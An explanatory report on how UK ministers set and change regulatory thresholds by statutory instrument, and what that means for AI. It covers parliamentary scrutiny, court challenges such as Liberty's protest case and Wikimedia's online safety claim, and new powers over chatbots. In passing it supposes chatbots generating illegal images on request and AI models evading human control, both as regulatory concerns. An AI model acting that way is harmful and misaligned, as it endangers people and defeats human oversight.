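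More time would probably not have changed these results, because a government with a majority usually wins the votes it contests. But without that time, MPs lose the chance to make a minister explain a decision in public, which can matter even when the result of the vote is certain. In the debates on the Online Safety Act thresholds, ministers first told MPs that the government had no power to include small websites and later accepted that it had chosen not to.

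Some SIs with large political consequences get no Commons debate, even when MPs have tabled motions against them. *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system* (Fowler, 2023) gives two examples: controls on trade between Great Britain and Northern Ireland, and the order that stopped the Scottish Parliament's Gender Recognition Reform Bill from becoming law. In March 2026 an MP asked the Deputy Speaker how the House could scrutinise an SI on support for asylum seekers after the Home Secretary had announced the changes in a speech to the press (Westminster Brief, *Point of Order*, 2026).

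### Short debates on affirmative SIs

An affirmative SI gets a debate, but often a brief one. *Living on a prayer (motion)* (Vangimalla and West, 2022) measured every debate on delegated legislation in the 2019–21 session.

| 2019–21 session | Commons | Lords |
|---|---|---|
| Made negative SIs debated | 8 | 16 |
| Median debate on made negative SIs | 70 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Median debate on affirmative SIs | 20 minutes | 46 minutes |
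| Affirmative debates of 10 minutes or less | 37 | 7 |

In evidence to a Commons committee in December 2024, the Hansard Society said the average debate in a Delegated Legislation Committee lasts 30 minutes, a third of the time allowed. In early 2024, eight of these committees finished in under 10 minutes.

The committees have little reason to take longer. The parties' whips, who organise their MPs' votes, choose the members, and the government has a majority. Membership changes with each SI, so most members know little about the subject and cannot build up expertise. Even if the government loses the vote in committee, the SI is not stopped, because the committee votes only on whether it has considered the SI (UK Parliament's *Motion to consider the instrument approved (House of Commons)*).

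Parliament also fixes the procedure for an SI when it passes the parent Act, often years before anyone knows what the SI will contain. MPs therefore have to spend time on affirmative SIs that nobody opposes, but struggle to get a debate on negative ones that worry them. In 2019–21 MPs spent more than three times as long on a typical negative SI that someone had challenged as on a typical affirmative one.

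### Whether members should be able to amend SIs

Several witnesses told the Lords Constitution Committee in 2018 that debates are largely pointless when nobody can change the text. Lord Newby, who led the Liberal Democrat peers, called the process "a pretty fair charade", and Lord Hope of Craighead, a former senior judge, compared it to "empty shadowboxing".

Others replied that amendments would defeat the purpose of delegating, because members could reopen arguments that Parliament had settled in the Act, and each SI would need about as much time as a bill. David Lidington, then a minister, thought amendments would blur the line between Acts and SIs. Baroness Smith of Basildon, who led the Labour opposition in the Lords, shared the worry about rerunning old arguments but also disliked that the only choices were to veto an SI or let it pass. Colin Reid, a law professor, suggested a compromise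 in which Parliament could correct flaws found during scrutiny but not change the policy.

The committee did not recommend a power to amend SIs. It thought ministers should respond to criticism by withdrawing an SI and laying a better one, and argued that a defeat need not be momentous because the minister can return with a revised text. This is reasonable for a compute threshold, since changing 10^26 to 10^27 takes a few minutes' drafting, but it works only if the minister agrees that the number is wrong.

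Peers have since tried to go further with the Statutory Instruments (Amendment) Bill, which would have allowed "conditional amendment" of SIs (Westminster Brief's *Statutory Instruments (Amendment) Bill [HL]*). Lord Thomas of Gresford, a Liberal Democrat, sponsored it. The bill passed the Lords in June 2025, and the Commons listed its second reading for 28 November 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Statutory Instruments (Amendment) Bill [HL] 2024-26 Alert Sample*. It did not become law before the session ended in spring 2026, and bills of this kind lapse at the end of a session.

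### Technical and contentious SIs

Parliament treats technical SIs differently from contentious ones, but the formal procedure explains little of the difference, because members decide how much effort to put in. Two drafts considered in 2026 followed the affirmative procedure. Only two people spoke when a Commons committee considered changes to the rules on trade in endangered species in June (Westminster Brief's *Draft Control of Trade in Endangered Species (Amendment and Revocation) Regulations 2026* (2026)). Seven spoke in January on regulations that would phase in increases in business rates, a tax on commercial property (Westminster Brief's *Draft Non-Domestic Rating (Chargeable Amounts) (England) Regulations 2026* (2026)).

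Debate time varies more between SIs in the Lords than in the Commons. One peer recalled that the Lords debate on the SI banning the protest group Palestine Action lasted three or four hours. In March 2026 the Lords approved regulations making technical changes under a new data law, and only the minister spoke in the chamber, to move the motion formally. A Grand Committee had considered the regulations two days earlier (Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations* (2026)).

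The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee sorts SIs by how much attention they need, which the procedures do not. It draws some to the special attention of the Lords, writes a paragraph of information on others and makes no comment on the rest. Its *13th Report of Session 2026–27* (2026) put three SIs in the first group and 10 in the second. One of the three, on special courts that supervise offenders, was a negative SI that would otherwise have needed no discussion.

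Technical regulations can still meet opposition in Parliament. The 2024 export controls on chips and the Online Safety Act thresholds both set numbers that determined which companies had to comply. The Lords committee made no comment on the export controls, while the online safety thresholds led to critical debates in both Houses. The most likely explanation is that charities, campaigners and members who had worked on the Act cared which websites the thresholds left out. Few people outside the industry had a similar interest in the export lists. An AI threshold could get either response, and a minister who raised one quietly would face much less opposition if no outside group was watching.

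The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments finds drafting errors, but sometimes only after the SI has taken effect. In 2016 it spotted a mistake in regulations on housing for homeless people a fortnight after they came into force. If a compute threshold were wrongly defined for a week or two, a developer could be free of duties it should have had, or stop work it was allowed to continue.

### The criticism from the Lords

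The Lords Constitution Committee concluded in 2018 that Parliament was doing "little more than rubber-stamping" SIs, because it could not amend them and ministers faced no real risk of defeat. It called this constitutionally unacceptable. The committee expected Parliament to leave technical SIs alone if they stayed within a policy that an Act had settled, but it objected to ministers using SIs for significant policy decisions. It warned that peers might stop showing restraint if this continued.

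Two reports in November 2021 made a stronger case for parliamentary control, after ministers had made large numbers of SIs for Brexit and the pandemic. *Democracy Denied?* (2021), by the Lords committee that examines powers in bills, argued that too much power had moved from Parliament to ministers. It recommended that departments follow a statement of principles, declare when a bill was a skeleton, and use a revised version of the government's drafting guide. *Government by Diktat*, by the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, criticised the SIs made under Acts that began as skeleton bills for leaving members to accept or reject important policy as a single package.

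The Hansard Society's *Delegated Legislation Review* describes how the problem tends to grow through a "ratchet" effect. Once Parliament has accepted a controversial power in one bill, ministers can cite it as a precedent when they ask for a similar power in the next. The review also rates the risk that Parliament will reject an SI as "negligible".

### The case for the present system

Counting rejections may understate Parliament's influence, because a department that expects criticism may change its draft before laying it or withdraw it afterwards. By April 2025 ministers had withdrawn 138 motions to approve affirmative SIs in the Commons (UK Parliament's *Motion to approve the instrument withdrawn (House of Commons)*). The database does not record their reasons, and many withdrawals may only reflect a change of timetable.

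The SIs that adapted EU law after Brexit provide better evidence. Under the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, ministers who wanted to use the negative procedure for some of these SIs first had to show them to a committee in each House, which could recommend the affirmative procedure instead. By mid-November 2018 the Lords committee had considered 61 proposals and recommended the change for six. The Commons committee had considered 68 and recommended it for 11, including most of the Lords committee's six. The government had accepted four of the Lords committee's recommendations and six of the Commons committee's, and had not yet replied to the rest. The recommendations did not bind ministers, but a minister who disagreed had to explain why. The committees were influencing the procedure, though, and a debate does not necessarily change what an SI says.

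Committees may also affect later SIs. The Lords committee had complained about the limited scale and funding of the pilot courts that supervise offenders. In 2026 the Ministry of Justice added three sites to the existing four, raised dedicated funding by more than 75% and published statistics on progress. The committee welcomed all three steps but asked for better data. Its complaints were not the only influence, because the ministry also thought the scheme was working.

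The Hansard Society, a leading critic of the system, accepts that parts of it work. In *What is the aim of parliamentary scrutiny of delegated legislation*, it described the two main scrutiny committees together as "sophisticated and effective", and noted that a small staff had to cover 2,323 statutory instruments in the 2017–19 session.

*The Province of Delegated Legislation*, by Jeff King, a legal scholar who has defended a proper place for delegated legislation, describes a widespread view that law made by ministers needs more democratic legitimacy, through greater oversight by the legislature, more public participation, or both. For a technical threshold, participation could matter more than a vote in Parliament, because a consultation reaches people who understand the subject while officials can still rewrite the text. In 2021, consultation led the government to narrow the investment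 screening definitions, and Parliament then approved the draft unchanged.

But the people who respond may not represent everyone affected. AI developers are more likely than the public to have the staff and motive to answer a technical consultation. Ministers can also skip consultation unless the parent Act requires it, as they did with the 2024 export controls. All the defences rely to some degree on ministers choosing to listen. The Constitution Committee would reply that ministers have more reason to listen if they think they could lose a vote.

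### The government's toolkit

The present government has accepted much of the criticism in principle. Lord Hermer, the Attorney General, said in October 2024 that the balance had "weighed too heavily in favour of delegated powers". In September 2025 the government added a toolkit to the Cabinet Office's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025), which departments use when they prepare bills. The toolkit sets a presumption that gets stronger with the importance of the change: the more significant it is, the more it belongs in an Act. It also tells departments that running out of time to develop a policy is unlikely to justify a delegated power, according to England and Fox. (Hansard Society's *Delegated Powers Toolkit* is a separate guide, which helps readers of a bill assess the powers in it.)

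The presumption would allow ministers to adjust the number in an AI threshold by SI, but would count against leaving the choice of regulated models, or their developers' duties, entirely to regulations. It cannot settle cases in between, such as replacing a compute threshold with a capability test, which could be a technical update or a change in the law's purpose.

The toolkit's early record is poor. In March 2026, six months after publishing it, the government asked for two broad powers over AI and children's access to online services. It justified the second by saying it had not settled the policy because a consultation was still running. England and Fox thought this directly contradicted the toolkit. They appear to be right about the second power, since the toolkit rules out a similar excuse. The toolkit is advice to departments, and no court or committee can enforce it. Two powers are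 too few to judge its effect on bills generally, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of bills before and after it.

### Sorting SIs by importance

The Hansard Society would rather change what happens after Parliament has granted a power. Hansard Society's *Proposals for a New System for Delegated Legislation* (2023) contains 13 proposals, built around a single procedure for all SIs:

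1. The minister lays every SI in draft, except in emergencies.
2. A joint committee of MPs and peers, with the help of a new specialist office, sorts the drafts by content.
3. Drafts that raise no legal, policy, drafting or procedural concerns go into Group A, and the minister can sign them at once.
4. The rest go into Group B. Permanent Commons committees examine them and can question ministers, officials and outside experts.
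5. MPs can approve a Group B draft on condition that the minister makes stated changes. Peers can ask the Commons to "think again".
6. For 30 sitting days after the minister signs an SI, any member can seek a vote to revoke it, unless the full Commons has already debated and approved it.

Conditional approval would let MPs influence an SI despite the ban on amendments. For example, they could approve a new compute threshold only if the minister also kept a named class of models in scope. The minister would have to accept the condition or lose the SI. A government with a majority could still vote down the condition, so the main gain would be longer scrutiny by MPs who knew the subject.

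The society expected most SIs to become law within weeks of laying, much as they do now, with delays only where members had serious concerns. That seems plausible for routine updates. However, the sorting committee would have great influence, and it could mistake a threshold change for a minor numerical update and place it in Group A, even if the change exempted several developers from the law. The 30-day period gives some protection against that mistake.

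Parliament does not appear to have adopted any of the 13 proposals. In December 2024 the society asked the Commons committee on modernising the House to make SI scrutiny its top priority for procedural reform (Hansard Society), and in March 2026 it was still arguing for a sorting system. The Delegated Legislation Committees it wants to abolish were still meeting in June. The narrower sorting system for SIs under the Brexit laws remains in use. In January and March 2026 a Commons committee agreed that two Home Office SIs could follow the negative procedure (UK Parliament). A wider system would need a new Act and a government willing to give up some control.

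In April 2026 the Lords Procedure and Privileges Committee's *7th Report* (2026) proposed a trial of an extra Grand Committee sitting for SIs on Tuesdays, and a 60-minute limit on SI debates in the chamber. Party managers could extend the limit in exceptional cases. The chair of the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee welcomed the extra sitting, but Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green peer, worried that the time limit could shut down debate on serious subjects such as the Palestine Action ban (Westminster Brief's *Procedure and Privileges Committee* (2026)). The committee planned to review the trial in spring 2027.

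## When can a court strike down a threshold set by regulation?

A court can quash a statutory instrument (SI), cancelling its legal effect, if the minister went beyond the power in the parent Act, decided irrationally, consulted unfairly or breached human rights. Parliament almost never stops an SI, and approval by both Houses does not protect one that fails on any of these grounds. Courts cannot quash an Act. A new figure for an AI threshold would probably survive a challenge if the Act clearly let ministers change the figure, but even an unsuccessful challenge could delay the rules that depend on the threshold.

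### The grounds for a challenge

People and organisations challenge SIs by judicial review, in which the High Court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its policy is good. England and Fox point out that claimants cannot use judicial review against the provisions of an Act, so the more of a policy ministers leave to regulations, the more of it is open to challenge. If an Act breaches human rights, a court can only declare the conflict and leave Parliament to respond.

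An SI is outside the minister's power if the parent Act, properly read, does not authorise it. It is irrational if no reasonable minister could have made it, for example because a flaw in the reasoning left it without a logical basis.

Unfair consultation is a narrow ground for striking down a threshold. Lord Justice Underhill (2025), in *National Council for Civil Liberties v The Secretary of State*, explained that ministers have no general duty to consult before they make law. They must consult if the parent Act requires it. They may also have to if they have promised to, if they have an established practice of consulting, or if failing to do so would be conspicuously unfair. A minister who chooses to hold a formal consultation must do so while the proposals can still change, and must give people enough information and time to reply.

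The human rights ground comes from the Human Rights Act 1998, which forbids ministers to act incompatibly with the European Convention on Human Rights unless an Act leaves them no choice. Only a "victim" can bring such a claim, normally someone the measure already affects directly. Judges often have to decide whether an interference with a right is proportionate, and they can disagree. In June 2026 the Court of Appeal restored the ban on Palestine Action less than four months after the High Court struck it down. Solicitors Journal's *Court of Appeal overturns Palestine Action proscription ruling* describes the decision as resetting how far courts defer to ministers on national security. A minister who defended an AI threshold on national security grounds could probably rely on that decision.

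### Legal aid and the narrow reading of powers

The leading modern case on powers to amend Acts concerned legal aid, which is public money for legal costs. The Legal Aid, Sentencing and Punishment of Offenders Act 2012 lists the kinds of civil legal service that qualify and lets the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible, change the list by SI, including by varying or omitting services.

In 2014 the Lord Chancellor put forward a draft order with a residence test for civil legal aid. With some exceptions, people would have qualified only if they were living in the UK lawfully and had at some time done so for 12 months in a row. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, argued that the minister could change which services qualified but could not exclude a group of people. The government argued that the power was wide enough to do so. According to ICLR's law report, *R (Public Law Project)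 v Lord Chancellor*, the High Court agreed with the charity and the Court of Appeal reversed that decision. In July 2016 the Supreme Court ruled for the charity.

The Supreme Court reasoned that the Act allocated legal aid by the type of case and the person's need, and that a residence test had nothing to do with either. Lord Neuberger, who gave the judgment, took the general approach that a court asks whether the minister's action is of a kind that Parliament must have contemplated when it granted the power. If there is real doubt about how far a Henry VIII power extends, the court chooses the narrower reading, but it should not invent a limit where there is little room for doubt.

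Judges take this stricter approach partly because of the weak parliamentary scrutiny that critics complain about. Neuberger quoted an earlier judge's remark that delegated legislation receives "much briefer, if any, examination by Parliament" and that members cannot amend it.

The ruling leaves ministers wide discretion to change a number and much less to change anything else. Under the hypothetical power to "amend this number" in an AI Act, an SI that kept the number but exempted UK-based developers would resemble the residence test, because it would select people on a basis unrelated to the one in the Act.

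### "Serious" and "more than minor"

Liberty, a civil liberties group, brought a case against the Home Secretary over a threshold expressed in words. Under the Public Order Act 1986, the police can impose conditions on a protest if they reasonably believe it may cause "serious disruption to the life of the community". Anyone who knowingly breaks the conditions may commit a crime. The Act did not define the phrase, and the police found it unclear. In 2022 Parliament gave the Home Secretary a Henry VIII power to make regulations about its meaning. Victoria Atkins, the minister in charge of the bill, had told MPs that the threshold would be "clarified, not changed".

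Early in 2023 the government tried to amend a different bill so that "serious disruption" would include any that was "more than minor". The Lords voted this down on 7 February. The government then put almost the same words into draft regulations under the 2022 power. The Home Office estimated that the regulations could increase police interventions in protests by up to 50%. The Lords committee that examines the policy of SIs knew of no precedent for using an SI to bring back what peers had rejected in a bill, and invited the House to reject the draft. Both Houses approved it, and the regulations took effect on 15 June. Liberty began its claim eight days later.

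In May 2024, the High Court dismissed Liberty's argument that the government had subverted Parliament by reviving a rejected proposal. According to the court's summary of the ruling, *Liberty v Home Office* (2024), no constitutional principle prevents Parliament from approving in an SI what it has refused to put in an Act. Liberty won on a more technical point, that a power to make regulations about the meaning of "serious" did not allow the Home Secretary to lower the threshold.

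In May 2025 the Court of Appeal agreed. The government's barrister, Sir James Eadie, argued that Parliament had left ministers free to choose any definition the words could bear. Underhill replied that "serious" implies a high threshold and "minor" a low one, and that the two could not overlap. Even if they could, he thought it unlikely that Parliament had meant to let a minister alter the balance between protesters and the public by SI. The importance of the right to protest, the criminal penalties and the general approach to Henry VIII powers all supported the narrower reading.

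Eadie's strongest argument was that Parliament itself had used "more than minor" to define serious disruption in the Public Order Act 2023. Underhill answered that Parliament can give a word an unusual meaning in its own Acts, but that does not mean it has allowed a minister to do the same.

In *R (Liberty) v. SSHD* (2024), the government had also asked the High Court to look less closely at the regulations because both Houses had approved them. The judges, Green and Kerr, refused. Whether a minister has a power depends on the Act that granted it, and a later vote on an SI does not change that Act.

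### Asking only one side

Liberty's second argument matters for AI because officials setting a technical threshold will probably talk to the companies that understand it. In December 2022 the Home Office discussed the definition with police leaders and sent them draft clauses with eight questions, but it did not approach anyone who spoke for protesters. The High Court held that this was a voluntary consultation and that leaving out one side made it unfair.

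The Court of Appeal disagreed. Its summary of *R (National Council for Civil Liberties) v Secretary of State* (2025) described the discussions as a sensible and necessary attempt to learn the views of the people who would apply the law. They were not a formal consultation, so the Home Office had no legal duty to hear from the other side.

By the same reasoning, officials could ask AI developers how to count training compute without also having to ask the developers' critics. The decision does not cover cases where a minister publishes a formal consultation and then hears only from industry, or where an Act names the people the minister must consult.

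### Wikipedia's challenge to the online safety thresholds

The closest case to a dispute over an AI threshold is the Wikimedia Foundation's challenge to the conditions for Category 1 under the Online Safety Act, which it brought with a volunteer editor known in court as BLN. One condition covers services that have more than 7 million UK users, recommend users' content and let people share it.

About 26 million people in the UK use Wikipedia each month. Most look up what they want and never see a recommendation. But the regulations define a recommender system so broadly that the definition might include the New Pages Feed, a tool that helps volunteer moderators find new articles to check. Category 1 services must let adults filter out content from people who have not verified their identity, which would be difficult for an encyclopaedia whose articles have many anonymous authors. The foundation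 said it might have to cut its UK readership by about three quarters to stay under the threshold.

Its first argument was that the minister had not properly considered, as the Act required, how these features affect the spread of content. Mr Justice Johnson (2025) rejected this on 11 August 2025 in *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*. The Act called for a general assessment across a vast number of services, and the minister did not have to study every way a feature might work.

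The second argument was irrationality. Johnson found that officials had told ministers that Wikipedia was a possible "outlier". They had considered excluding it by exempting charities or services without advertising, but advised against this because it might create loopholes. Further research would have taken time, and Ofcom thought it had no power to do it until the first regulations were in force. Johnson accepted that the criteria were imperfect but found no basic flaw in their logic. Policy-makers may choose a broad rule that covers some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones, and nobody had offered a fully worked-out alternative.

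The foundation also argued that rigid rules suit benefits or immigration, where officials decide huge numbers of cases, but don't suit a group of fewer than 20 services. Johnson agreed that the contexts differed, but reasoned that Parliament had chosen general thresholds over case-by-case decisions and the minister had to follow that choice. There are also few developers of the largest AI models, and under this reasoning one of them would struggle to demand individual treatment that the relevant Act did not provide.

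Parliamentary approval counted for a little more here than in Liberty's case. Johnson treated the votes of both Houses and the regulator's advice as reasons to be slow to call the decision irrational, but held that neither put it beyond review.

### What the judge left open

The human rights arguments failed because the claimants could not show that they were victims. The foundation had told Ofcom that Wikipedia was outside Category 1, but told the court that it was probably inside. Neither side asked the judge to decide which was correct, so he could not say that the regulations affected Wikipedia.

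Johnson said the ruling did not give ministers and Ofcom "a green light" to impede Wikipedia's operations significantly. The foundation could challenge a decision by Ofcom to put Wikipedia in Category 1. If that decision were lawful but Wikipedia could not continue operating, the minister might have to amend the regulations or exempt services of its kind. A court could review a failure to act compatibly with human rights.

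Figueiredo (2025) reported in *Platforms won't know UK online safety obligations until mid-2026 under new plan* that the case had led Ofcom to rethink its approach to proportionality. On 10 July 2026 Ofcom told the foundation that Wikipedia was not currently in Category 1. In a statement published in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost (2026), the foundation attributed this to "a novel reading of the law".

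Ofcom may have put Wikipedia on its list of "emerging" services because it thought the site recommended content but had no relevant sharing feature. Wikipedia would then need more than 34 million users to qualify, and its 26 million is about 76% of that, just enough for the list. The foundation lost in court but avoided the duties for the time being.

### How an AI threshold would fare

If an Act set a compute figure and gave ministers the power to amend it, a developer would have little chance of showing that a new figure was outside that power. Ministers would face a greater risk if the Act relied on a descriptive phrase, such as "exceptionally capable models", and let them define it. A definition that included every model trained with more than 10^23 operations would be open to Liberty's argument, since Epoch AI already knew of more than 300 such models in 2025.

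Johnson's judgment suggests that a claim of irrationality would also be difficult to win. A developer could show that some models with little training compute are more dangerous than larger ones, but a court might well accept compute as a rough measure if officials had considered its weaknesses. The government would find the claim harder to defend if the claimant could point to a better measure that was ready to use. The EU's AI Act already lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the compute figure, so a British minister who rejected that option would need a reason.

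Even when ministers win, a case can take up the months that the SI was supposed to save.

| Rule | Start | Final ruling | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residence test for legal aid | Draft in 2014 | July 2016 | Never took effect |
| "More than minor" disruption | In force 15 June 2023 | 2 May 2025 | In force for over 22 months, then quashed |
| Category 1 thresholds | In force 27 February 2025 | 11 August 2025 | Upheld, but the register came 11 months later |

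The High Court heard the Wikimedia challenge quickly because the case was delaying the Act's later duties, and Johnson gave judgment within three weeks of the hearing. Most of the delay to those duties came after the judgment. Part of it was to let companies comment on Ofcom's provisional decisions, and a careful regulator might have allowed time for that even without the case.

In Liberty's case, the High Court suspended its order while the government appealed, so the police could keep using regulations that two courts eventually found unlawful. An AI developer might similarly spend nearly two years complying with a threshold that the minister had no power to set.

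England and Fox argue that the risk from a legal challenge is fairly contained when regulations deal only with operational detail, but that a challenge can endanger a whole policy when regulations contain its core. If a court quashed an SI that had raised the threshold in an Act from 10^26 to 10^27, the threshold would return to 10^26 and the Act's duties would still apply. If the Act had left the figure entirely to regulations and the court quashed the first set, no developer would have any duties under the Act until the minister made new regulations.

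## Which powers over AI have UK ministers been given?

The UK has no general AI Act and no compute threshold in force, but ministers can regulate particular uses of AI by statutory instrument (SI). Two Acts of 2026 let them bring more chatbots under online safety law and restrict children's access to online services, which can include AI services. A cyber security bill, still in Parliament in early December 2026, would let them make rules about AI agents in essential services such as energy and health. The government also plans powers to allow products to be tested under relaxed rules. Most of these powers let ministers decide policy, not just update numbers.

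### The promised frontier AI bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models (frontier models). The new government set out its programme in the King's Speech that July, saying more cautiously that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. More than two years later, no such bill appears to have reached Parliament.

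In the meantime, ministers rely on older laws that Parliament did not write for frontier models. When a peer asked in February 2026 how well the law dealt with AI cyber threats, the government replied that existing rules already applied to AI, including data protection, competition, equality and online safety law, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but it depends on developers to provide them. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs on 12 October that officials had been working with the companies and the US government to keep that access. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer who had opposed the online safety thresholds, wanted to strengthen the institute. He proposed a clause on its "standards, inspection and enforcement powers",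 according to a list of amendments to the cyber bill published by UK Parliament.

Responsibility for AI has also moved. After Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in the summer of 2026, he dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to Pinsent Masons, AI went to the Cabinet Office and cyber security to the culture department. The firm also reported a think-tank director's fear that the split would stall the cyber bill, but the bill has since completed most of its remaining stages.

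Narayan's October statement did not list a frontier AI bill among the government's next steps on AI risk. In a Cabinet Office press release the same day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The only legislation he named was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government had introduced that bill to protect hospitals, energy networks and similar services from cyber attacks, and it has become the main route for putting rules about autonomous AI into UK law.

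### More chatbots under the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 already covers some chatbots. One that searches the live web counts as a search service, and one that lets users share content with each other counts as a user-to-user service. A chatbot that answers only from its own model and has no sharing function is neither. If a company offers two versions of a chatbot without a sharing function, both will produce illegal images on request, and only one can search the web, the Act's duties on illegal content apply only to that version.

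The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers a power to close this gap. In the form the government tabled in March, it adds a section 216A to the Online Safety Act. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), regulations under the section could:

- bring generative AI services that are currently unregulated within the Act;
- exempt some types of service, or set threshold conditions that a service must meet before it has any duties;
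- give providers duties that match or resemble the existing ones on illegal content, including the reporting of child sexual abuse material;
- give Ofcom matching functions, such as assessing risks, demanding information and enforcing the duties;
- cover a service based abroad, if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to think its illegal AI-generated content poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

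The main limit is that ministers may use the power only to reduce the risk of harm to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI to commit or help with "priority offences", the serious crimes listed in the Online Safety Act. Because the regulations can amend the Act itself, this is a Henry VIII power, and both Houses must approve each set in draft.

The government gave two reasons for taking a power instead of writing the duties into the bill. First, chatbots work differently from search engines and social media, so they might need tailored duties, and the government did not yet have the evidence to say what those should be. Second, it wanted to be able to act after consulting, without waiting for another suitable bill. The second reason is strong, because after the government decided to regulate managed service providers, it took three years for a bill to come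 along.

England and Fox, of the Hansard Society, objected in March mainly to the breadth of the power. Section 216A lets ministers amend any provision of the Online Safety Act, provided the change is connected with one of the two purposes. It also states that the power "includes" applying particular duties to AI providers. The Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee has repeatedly warned about this word, because listing what a power includes does not limit it to those things. England and Fox thought ministers could use the section to create criminal offences, impose charges or give themselves further powers to make law. Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, noted that the new offences could apply to users as well as companies, for example to users who possess an AI tool designed to generate illegal content.

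They also questioned whether regulations were needed. If the government only wanted to give AI providers the same duties as search engines, it could have written those duties into the bill, as it had for search engines in 2023, when members of both Houses took a close interest in the wording. A power granted through section 216A might also be subject to a weaker parliamentary procedure than section 216A itself requires.

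The government called the power "appropriately constrained and predictable" because it expects the new duties to match existing ones. That expectation reflects how ministers meant to use the power in March 2026. Within months, there was a new Prime Minister and the department that had designed the policy no longer existed. Later ministers and courts are bound by the wording of the section, not by that expectation.

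The purpose limit in section 216A restricts what ministers can do. After Liberty's case on protest law, a court seems unlikely to accept regulations against lawful chatbot conversations that ministers disliked. The limit also makes section 216A unsuitable for most frontier AI risks. Ministers could not use it to make a developer test whether a model evades human control, unless they could tie the test to illegal content or a priority offence.

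Still, section 216A is the closest ministers now have to an AI threshold power, because of its threshold conditions. In setting these, ministers would face the same choice as with Category 1 of the Online Safety Act, between the number of users, which is easy to measure, and some better indicator of danger. For Category 1, the Act required Ofcom to do research and give advice first. The government's memorandum on section 216A mentions a period of consultation but no such step, so ministers might have a freer choice and less evidence.

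Ministers do not seem close to using the power. In an October statement, Narayan discussed deepfakes and "nudification" tools, which make fake naked images of real people, but announced no regulations under section 216A.

### Children's access to online services

The second power came from a disagreement between the two Houses. Peers amended the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill so that ministers would have to make regulations requiring social media platforms to keep out children under 16. The government asked MPs to replace that amendment with a power of its own. England and Fox described both versions in March, before the bill became an Act.

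| | Lords' amendment | Government's replacement, as tabled |
|---|---|---|
| Are regulations compulsory? | Yes | No, ministers have a power |
| Which services? | All social media platforms | Any internet service ministers specify |
| What age? | Under 16 | Ministers choose |
| What restriction? | Children cannot become users | Ministers choose, from a full ban to limits on single features |
| Who checks compliance, and how? | For the regulations | For the regulations |

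The Lords' version would have left ministers to work out the details of a policy that Parliament had chosen, but the replacement let them choose the policy too. An SI could impose a digital curfew, cap a child's daily time on a service, or require an age check for one feature and not for another. It could apply to virtual private networks, which people use to hide their location, or to generative AI services. Ministers could therefore stop children under a certain age from using a chatbot or one of its features, such as romantic role play.

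Unlike section 216A, this power doesn't depend on illegality, so a minister who thought AI companions were bad for 13-year-olds would not have to show that the companions broke the law. Its Henry VIII element is narrower, though. It covers only consequential changes to Acts, which are changes that a new rule makes necessary elsewhere. Parliament has to approve the regulations but, as with any SI, cannot amend them.

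The government justified the power by saying that its consultation was still running, a reason England and Fox thought contradicted the government's own toolkit. They accepted that governments need flexibility when technology changes fast, but thought the larger motive was political pressure to be seen to act on children's safety. They also expected legal challenges, because restricting what children can see online raises questions of freedom of expression, privacy and discrimination law.

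Some of what the government wanted to keep flexible does go out of date. A list of platforms written into an Act in 2026 would soon miss new ones, and methods of checking age are improving. Parliament could have allowed for this by fixing the age limit and the duty in the Act and leaving the list of services to SIs. Unlike a compute threshold, an age limit doesn't become outdated as technology changes, so there was little technical reason to leave it to regulations.

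Ministers also introduced both powers late in their bills' passage. They tabled section 216A during the Lords report stage, after the bill had finished its Commons stages, and the children's power later still, when the Houses were exchanging amendments. MPs had no committee stage on either power, so they took no evidence and did not examine the text line by line. They could change the powers only in a debate with a fixed time limit, after which backbench amendments normally fall without a vote. Hall wrote that it was unclear how Parliament could exercise "informed legislative choice" at "break-neck speed".

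### What the cyber bill fixes and what it leaves open

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill gives ministers back the power to amend the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations. It also sets some thresholds itself, including 1 and 10 megawatts for data centres.

Electrical power is a crude measure, but thresholds based on it include the sites that matter for frontier AI. The 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the earlier 10^26 training run example would draw at least 17 megawatts at their rated 700 watts each, before any cooling. Any UK data centre able to do that work in four months would exceed both thresholds. However, the duties concern the security of the data centre's systems, not the models trained there.

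Because these figures are in a bill, Parliament can change them, and so can the government in response to objections. In the Lords, the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, tabled amendments to narrow the test for companies that remotely control electrical appliances, so that it would cover only those that help balance the electricity system. UK Parliament's published list of these amendments also includes a proposal by two other peers, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, to bring "an AI product or service" within the bill.

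The bill leaves the rest to regulations. The UK Government counts 11 delegated powers in the bill as introduced. The table, drawn from the department's memorandum published by UK Parliament, lists the powers that matter most for thresholds.

| What ministers could do | Limit | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Bring a new activity under the rules | It must be essential to the economy or to daily life in some part of the UK | Consultation, then affirmative |
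| Decide how serious an incident must be before a company reports it | It must serve the security or resilience of essential services' systems | Consultation, then affirmative |
| Raise the maximum fine | £17 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is higher | Affirmative |
| Increase the £17 million figure | Inflation only | Negative |
| Change purely procedural rules | Must not add duties | Negative |
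| Change what ministers must cover in their reports on the law | Must concern the content of those reports | Affirmative |

The bill would let ministers define a "significant" incident. A company would have to notify its regulator within 24 hours of learning of one and send a full report within 72 hours. If ministers defined the term loosely, small companies would spend their time reporting trivial faults, but if they defined it strictly, regulators would hear about a new kind of attack only after it had done a lot of damage. The government wants to talk to industry before settling the definition, although the powers would be available from the day the bill becomes law.

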